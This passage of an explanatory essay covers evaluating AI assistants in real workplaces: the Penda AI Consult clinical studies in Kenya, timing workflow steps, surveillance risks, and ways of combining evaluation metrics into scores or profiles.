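At first the warnings had little effect. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. During the first month, Penda staff watched clinicians at work and found that the advice often arrived too late because the system slowed when many people used it at once. Engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. From March, Penda also appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

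Doctors who did not know which clinicians had AI then looked for errors in the notes from a sample of visits.

| Fewer errors with AI than without | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Both reductions in the first month could easily have been due to chance. The improvement between the two periods could be too, going by the published margins of error, although Korom and colleagues treat it as evidence that the active introduction worked. The fall in unresolved warnings is clearer evidence that clinicians had begun to use the tool differently. Penda improved the tool's speed, the instructions to the model and the coaching at about the same time, so the study can't show which of these mattered most.

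Visits with the tool had better results but took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, which works out to roughly 48 minutes of extra consultation time per error, though it also prevented errors in diagnosis during that time. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how many patients are waiting. Some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer notes and the doctors judged only what was in them. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

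Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The trial followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days to see whether their treatment failed, for example because they came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

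The trial also measured earlier steps, which helps explain the result. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that carried red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. Clinicians with the tool still wrote better notes and were more likely to choose an appropriate treatment. But most patients in primary care recover anyway, so better treatment can prevent only a few failures. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a modest improvement.

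Penda gave clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The extra time in the earlier study may therefore have come partly from Penda's efforts to make clinicians deal with every warning.

### Measuring a workflow step by step

An evaluator first maps the steps as people actually carry them out, which may differ from the official procedure. Obong'o and colleagues combined the system's logs with interviews and sessions in which clinicians walked through a consultation. They found five points at which a clinician had to decide how to use the tool, from whether to open it to whether to adopt its treatment plan. Some clinicians at Penda wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even excellent advice would have come too late. An evaluator who had read only the procedure would not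 have known to look for this. For discharge letters, the map might include gathering the notes, drafting, editing, a senior doctor's approval and the family doctor's first use of the letter.

Next, the hospital has to record how long each step takes and how often letters go through it again. The average time for a finished letter is

*T* = sum over steps of (hours per pass × average number of passes)

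The second factor can turn a time saving into a loss. In the ten-hour example, suppose approvers used to accept every report but now send one in four AI-drafted reports back for a second review and approval. The average report then takes 2 + 1.25 × (4 + 3) = 10.75 hours, which is longer than it took without AI.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* argues that evaluators should find ways to measure concerns such as whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework. Asking staff can show where to look, but the METR trials are a good reason not to accept their estimates of time saved. Record systems can supply many of the times automatically, but they are less able to distinguish ten minutes of careful reading from ten minutes in which the letter was open on a screen while the doctor was with a patient, so somebody should observe a sample of the work directly.

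Checking should count as a cost even when it is part of someone's normal duties. More senior people often do it, and their time costs more. If a drafter's hour costs $30 and a reviewer's or approver's costs $60, the ten-hour report costs $480 without AI. The nine-hour version also costs $480, because AI saves two hours at $30 but adds one at $60.

Finally, the evaluator needs an end result that the organisation already values. A hospital might use the time until the family doctor has a correct letter, or how often family doctors have to phone the ward about a letter. The evaluator should also check that a better figure means a better result. At Penda, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had expected medicines and were satisfied to get them. A clinic that aimed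 to lose fewer patients to competitors could have encouraged bad prescribing.

The end result also has to be common enough to measure. Agweyu's team report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A hospital will usually have to pair a very important outcome that rarely changes with an earlier outcome that it can measure well, such as drug mistakes in signed letters.

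### Whether results transfer

A workflow study describes one organisation at one time, and its result may not apply elsewhere. Penda is a private urban network that already audited its clinicians' work. He and colleagues regard their company, which had no limit on AI spending, as close to the best case. Results can also differ within an organisation. At that company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was not statistically significant.

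A study is more useful to other organisations if it reports each step separately. Suppose a second office spends eight hours on drafting and one each on review and approval. If AI again halves the drafting time and adds an hour of review, the job falls from ten hours to seven, a saving of 30%, compared with 10% in the first office. The second office could work this out from the first one's table, but not from the overall figure of 10%. The calculation assumes AI affects each step the same way in both offices, which the second office could check with a short trial.

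### Good systems in poor workflows

A whole-workflow result can also make a good system look useless. If Penda had judged AI Consult only by how often clinicians resolved its warnings in the first weeks, it might have blamed the model when slow software was part of the problem. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* warns against attributing to a model effects that come from the constraints or incentives around it. Conversely, careful reviewers can correct every mistake a bad assistant makes, so that the finished letters look excellent and the problem shows only in the hours the reviewers spend.

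The remedy is to measure the system's own output and the intermediate steps as well as the end result. The Kenyan trial did this, so its disappointing main result is still informative. The advice was mostly sound, but clinicians often did not follow it fully, so a better model alone might change little. A benchmark of medical knowledge could have shown only that the advice was mostly sound, and a count of treatment failures could not have shown either fact.

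### When measurement becomes surveillance

Timing every step of a workflow means timing the people who do it. In the software company's records, activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total. Such data can help detect overwork, but a manager could also use it against an individual. He's team worked with anonymised data, whereas Penda gave clinicians their own figures and their rank among colleagues.

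Penda presented this as encouragement, and it may have helped, since unresolved warnings became much rarer after it began. It also gave clinicians a reason to clear a warning even when they disagreed with it, for example by changing the notes instead of the treatment. Among the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved, the rate rose again towards the end of the study, so the pressure did not work on everyone.

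A hospital can avoid much of this by keeping the evaluation separate from staff appraisal. It needs to know how long a letter spends at each step and how often one comes back, but ward totals usually show this without naming doctors. Very small teams are harder to protect, because staff on a ward with two senior doctors can easily guess whose approvals are slow. Coaching requires individual figures, but the hospital could let doctors see their own without passing them to managers. Keeping evaluation and appraisal separate would also improve the data, since doctors who expect their times to affect their careers have a reason to sign letters quickly without correcting mistakes.

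## Whether to combine the dimensions into one score

Suppose the hospital has measured everything the critics asked for. Its assistant writes accurate letters and suits the record system, but doctors rarely catch its mistakes and its quality has declined since the spring. The hospital still has to decide whether to keep it, and one option is to combine these mixed results into a single score.

### The four-axis score

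Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose this formula for a system's effectiveness in use:

*U* = 0.3*T* + 0.25*H* + 0.2*R* + 0.25*C*

*T*, *H*, *R* and *C* are scores from 0 to 1 for technical performance, human factors, stability over time and contextual fit. The example weights are for high-stakes uses such as clinical decisions, and evaluators can adjust them.

To show what the formula adds, they imagine a system with *T* = 0.9 and *H* = *R* = 0.2. It would look strong on technical metrics alone, but they calculate a total of only 0.55, "correctly flagging potential deployment issues". They do not give *C*, but the other three scores contribute 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.36, so *C* must be 0.76. The example therefore describes a system that suits its workplace rather well. If *C* were also 0.2, the total would be 0.41.

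The formula has no cut-off, so an organisation can't tell whether a total of 0.55 is too low until it sets one. The guidance in an appendix is to set thresholds according to how critical the deployment is, but it includes no figures. A mediocre system that scores 0.55 on every axis would also get the same total as the system in the example, which has serious trouble with its users and is unstable over time. A hospital would want to treat the two differently.

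Evaluators must also convert each result to a scale from 0 to 1, and how they do this can matter as much as the weights. If doctors catch 60% of the mistakes planted in test letters, *H* could be 0.6. But if the hospital scores 50% or below as 0, *H* becomes 0.2 for the same result, and *U* falls by 0.1.

### Adding, multiplying and setting minimums

Adding the scores lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) call such methods compensatory. In the four-axis formula, a gain of 0.1 in *T* cancels a loss of 0.12 in *H*.

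Changing the weights does not solve this. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves that under any set of positive weights, a system can get a higher total than another despite being worse on a critical dimension. With the weights above, a system with perfect scores on three dimensions and zero for human factors gets 0.75, which beats a system that scores 0.7 on all four.

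A weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead:

*G* = *T*⁰·³ × *H*⁰·²⁵ × *R*⁰·² × *C*⁰·²⁵

The table compares the system from the example, with *C* at 0.76, and an even one that scores 0.5 on every axis.

| Method | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Minimum of 0.4 on every axis | Rejected | Accepted |

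The gap between the two kinds of mean in the first two rows is useful in itself. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how economically organisations use AI, treats a wide gap as a sign that a good average depends on strong metrics making up for a weak one.

Multiplying reduces compensation but still permits a lot of it. *PRISM* (2025), a paper on searching financial documents, scores systems by their ratios to three requirements: an answer within 30 seconds, a cost of at most 25 cents and a quality of at least 0.65. It combines the ratios in a weighted geometric mean, and a score of 1 means a system meets the requirements overall. One example system takes six seconds, costs one cent, has a quality of 0.90 and scores 4.26. If its quality fell to 0.05, which would make it useless, its speed and low cost would still keep its score just above 1.

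Stricter formulas can be too harsh. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applied several to GPT-5's scores for ten mental abilities. The ordinary average was 58%, the geometric mean was 16%, and the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, was 0%. GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its true geometric mean was also zero. Fourati got 16% only by replacing that zero with a tiny positive number, and a different number would have given a different result.

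Minimum thresholds avoid this problem because a high score on one dimension can't make up for failing another. Any minimum above 0.2 for human factors or stability would reject the system in the example. Thresholds can't rank the systems that pass, so Lonkar applies them first and then allows a combined score for ranking.

Someone still has to choose the minimums. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that refusing to combine metrics only postpones the value judgement until that choice. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. The right number depends on the system's role. A skin-cancer detector that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, but one that only supports family doctors might be useful with a lower score.

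Accuracy already combines different kinds of error, since it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal mistakes. One skin-cancer app advertises 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that a program that never detected it could score about as well across the whole population. *T* can therefore hide a serious failure even before anyone combines it with *H*, *R* or *C*.

### One index, a separate safety score or a profile

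AgentPulse, an index of 50 agents by Gao and colleagues, combines all its dimensions into one score. Benchmark scores get 35% of the weight, adoption 25%, online sentiment 20%, and the health of the surrounding software project 20%. Gao and colleagues call these weights a starting assumption, not an optimum, but adding ten percentage points to any one of them moved no agent by more than one place in the ranking.

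Their main evidence that the index is valid covers only part of it. They compared the benchmark and sentiment scores, which make up 55% of the weight, with popularity across 35 agents. The correlation was 0.52 with stars on GitHub, where users mark projects they like, and 0.49 with the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. They left out the other two components because these use GitHub data, which would have made the test circular. Some overlap remains, because about one in twenty posts used for the sentiment score comes from GitHub or Stack Overflow.

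Popularity is a poor measure of deployment value, and a confusing agent may attract as many questions as a useful one. Among the 11 agents with published SWE-bench scores, the full index had almost no correlation (0.03) with those scores. Some difference is reasonable, since an index that copied the benchmark would add nothing, but much of it arises because closed products such as OpenAI's Codex receive adoption scores of zero. If Codex had Claude Code's adoption score, its total would rise from 0.46 to 0.56 and it would overtake OpenHands, an open-source rival. A buyer who saw only the total could not tell whether a product was unpopular or its adoption data were missing.

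Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their safety score is

*S* = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

where a severe violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. An agent that does severe harm in 1% of tasks therefore gets 0.99. If its other three dimensions averaged 0.80, including safety in the average would raise its overall score to 0.85.

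Keeping safety separate prevents that, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that makes minor slips in 4% of tasks also gets 0.99. A hospital would therefore want both a minimum safety score and a separate limit on severe violations.

Mondal and Bhardwaj prefer a profile that reports results separately for each group of users, because "aggregation is itself a form of concealment". Their imaginary coding assistant, DevAssist, scores +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. The weighted average is +0.18 with weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, but −0.06 with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. With a single score, the decision to buy would depend on the weights, whereas the profile suggests giving the tool only to senior engineers and keeping it out of security review.

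Even this profile contains totals, because each group's figure combines several indicators. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that decisions require some ranking, and they allow a weighted total for reporting. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies similar reasoning to the strength of evidence. An evaluator may have good evidence about one kind of request and none about another, and a single grade for both would hide that gap.

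Profiles have a practical drawback. The OECD, which publishes many economic indexes, argues that composite scores are easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, though it concedes that people often misread composites when they can't see how they are made. A hospital board that receives 20 separate figures will still weigh them against each other, but nobody can check the weights its members use.

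The hospital could sensibly start by setting limits on serious harm and rejecting any assistant that exceeds them. It could then look for groups of patients or staff who do badly with the remaining assistants. A combined score is safest at the end, for choosing between assistants the hospital would be content to use.

### When trust becomes a number

All these methods turn trust and fit into numbers, which may repeat the mistake critics see in using accuracy. If hospitals bought assistants based on a trust questionnaire, suppliers could raise their scores with more confident prose, and Goodhart's law would apply to trust as well. AgentPulse has to filter out coordinated promotional posts, which Gao and colleagues call an arms race. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures.

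Even when nobody is gaming a score, it can also miss what made the dimension important. The contextual score in the four-axis formula covers legal compliance, financial return and workflow. Averaging these would let an assistant offset a breach of privacy law by saving money. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would get an excellent score for consistency. Doctors may distrust an assistant for a reason that no questionnaire includes, such as letters that never mention that a frail patient lives alone.

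Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reply to a related complaint, that such measures are too subjective. They say subjective ratings reflect the experience that determines whether people adopt a system, and that researchers can standardise and validate them. This doesn't address gaming, because a validated questionnaire may stop being valid once suppliers design products to score well on it.

A better safeguard is to keep some of the evidence as written observations and allow these to block a launch, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o episode. At the hospital, a few doctors and a pharmacist could use the assistant for two weeks and stop its introduction by writing down what went wrong, however good its scores were. A supplier can't easily optimise for an objection that nobody has raised yet. But staff could use a veto to resist any change, so the hospital should require a specific reason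 and set a date to reconsider. Testers can also miss the real problem, as OpenAI's did.

Evaluators who have already seen the scores could also choose weights to justify almost any decision. In the four-axis example, the total could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on the weights. Lonkar therefore wants evaluators to fix weights and limits before they see the results, and not to relax a limit because a system has missed it. Mondal and Bhardwaj add that openly recorded choices are less subjective than the unstated ones that benchmark designers make.

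Fixing the metrics early limits the evaluator's discretion, but publishing them lets the supplier optimise for them. The hospital can reduce this problem by announcing what it will measure and the limits it will apply, while keeping the test cases private and using new ones for each evaluation.

### What extra metrics cost

Developers may object that more metrics will slow them down. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues answer that a small core set takes little effort and that finding problems early often speeds up deployment, but they provide no data. Whether checks save time depends on how often they find problems. If a check delays each release by two weeks and a failed launch wastes 12 weeks, the check saves time on average only if it prevents a failed launch in more than one release in six. A check that prevents fewer will slow development, though it may still be worth having if a failed launch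 would harm patients.

Some metrics cause hardly any delay. Doctors can fill in a short questionnaire while a trial is running anyway. Ruling out rare mistakes takes much longer. If a test finds no errors, the number of cases needed to show that the error rate is below *η* is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *η*)

at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one letter in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, Lonkar's formula requires about 2,995 letters without one. A hospital that checks 50 letters a day would need 60 days. If the supplier updated the model every month, the hospital would never finish testing a version before the next one arrived. A limit of one in 100 requires only 299 letters, or six days. Both figures assume that the letters are independent, and letters from the same ward often aren't, so the true numbers are higher.

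Extra thresholds also cause more false alarms, as frequent checks do, so the hospital should add a test only if the result could change its decision.

A technical benchmark is enough for some purposes. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept benchmarks for rapid development and for tracking abilities when little is at stake. A developer comparing 40 versions of a model in a week mainly needs to know which ones to discard. A benchmark may also be enough when only correctness matters and a program can check it, as with a formal mathematical proof.

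When mistakes are cheap, even human checking may not be worthwhile. Lonkar calculates that checking an output reduces the expected loss only if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

where *q* is the chance that the output is right, *r* is the chance that it is still wrong after checking, *c* is the cost of a check and *L* is the loss from a mistake. Suppose a check costs $2 and *r* is 0.05. If a mistake in a meeting summary costs $5, checking is worthwhile only when fewer than 55% of summaries are right. If a mistake in a discharge letter costs $1,000, it is worthwhile unless about 95% of letters are right.

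An assistant that is right 90% of the time could summarise meetings unchecked, and a benchmark based on similar meetings would give the buyer most of the information needed. If a hospital used the same assistant to write discharge letters, doctors would need to check them, so the hospital would also have to find out how many mistakes its doctors miss.
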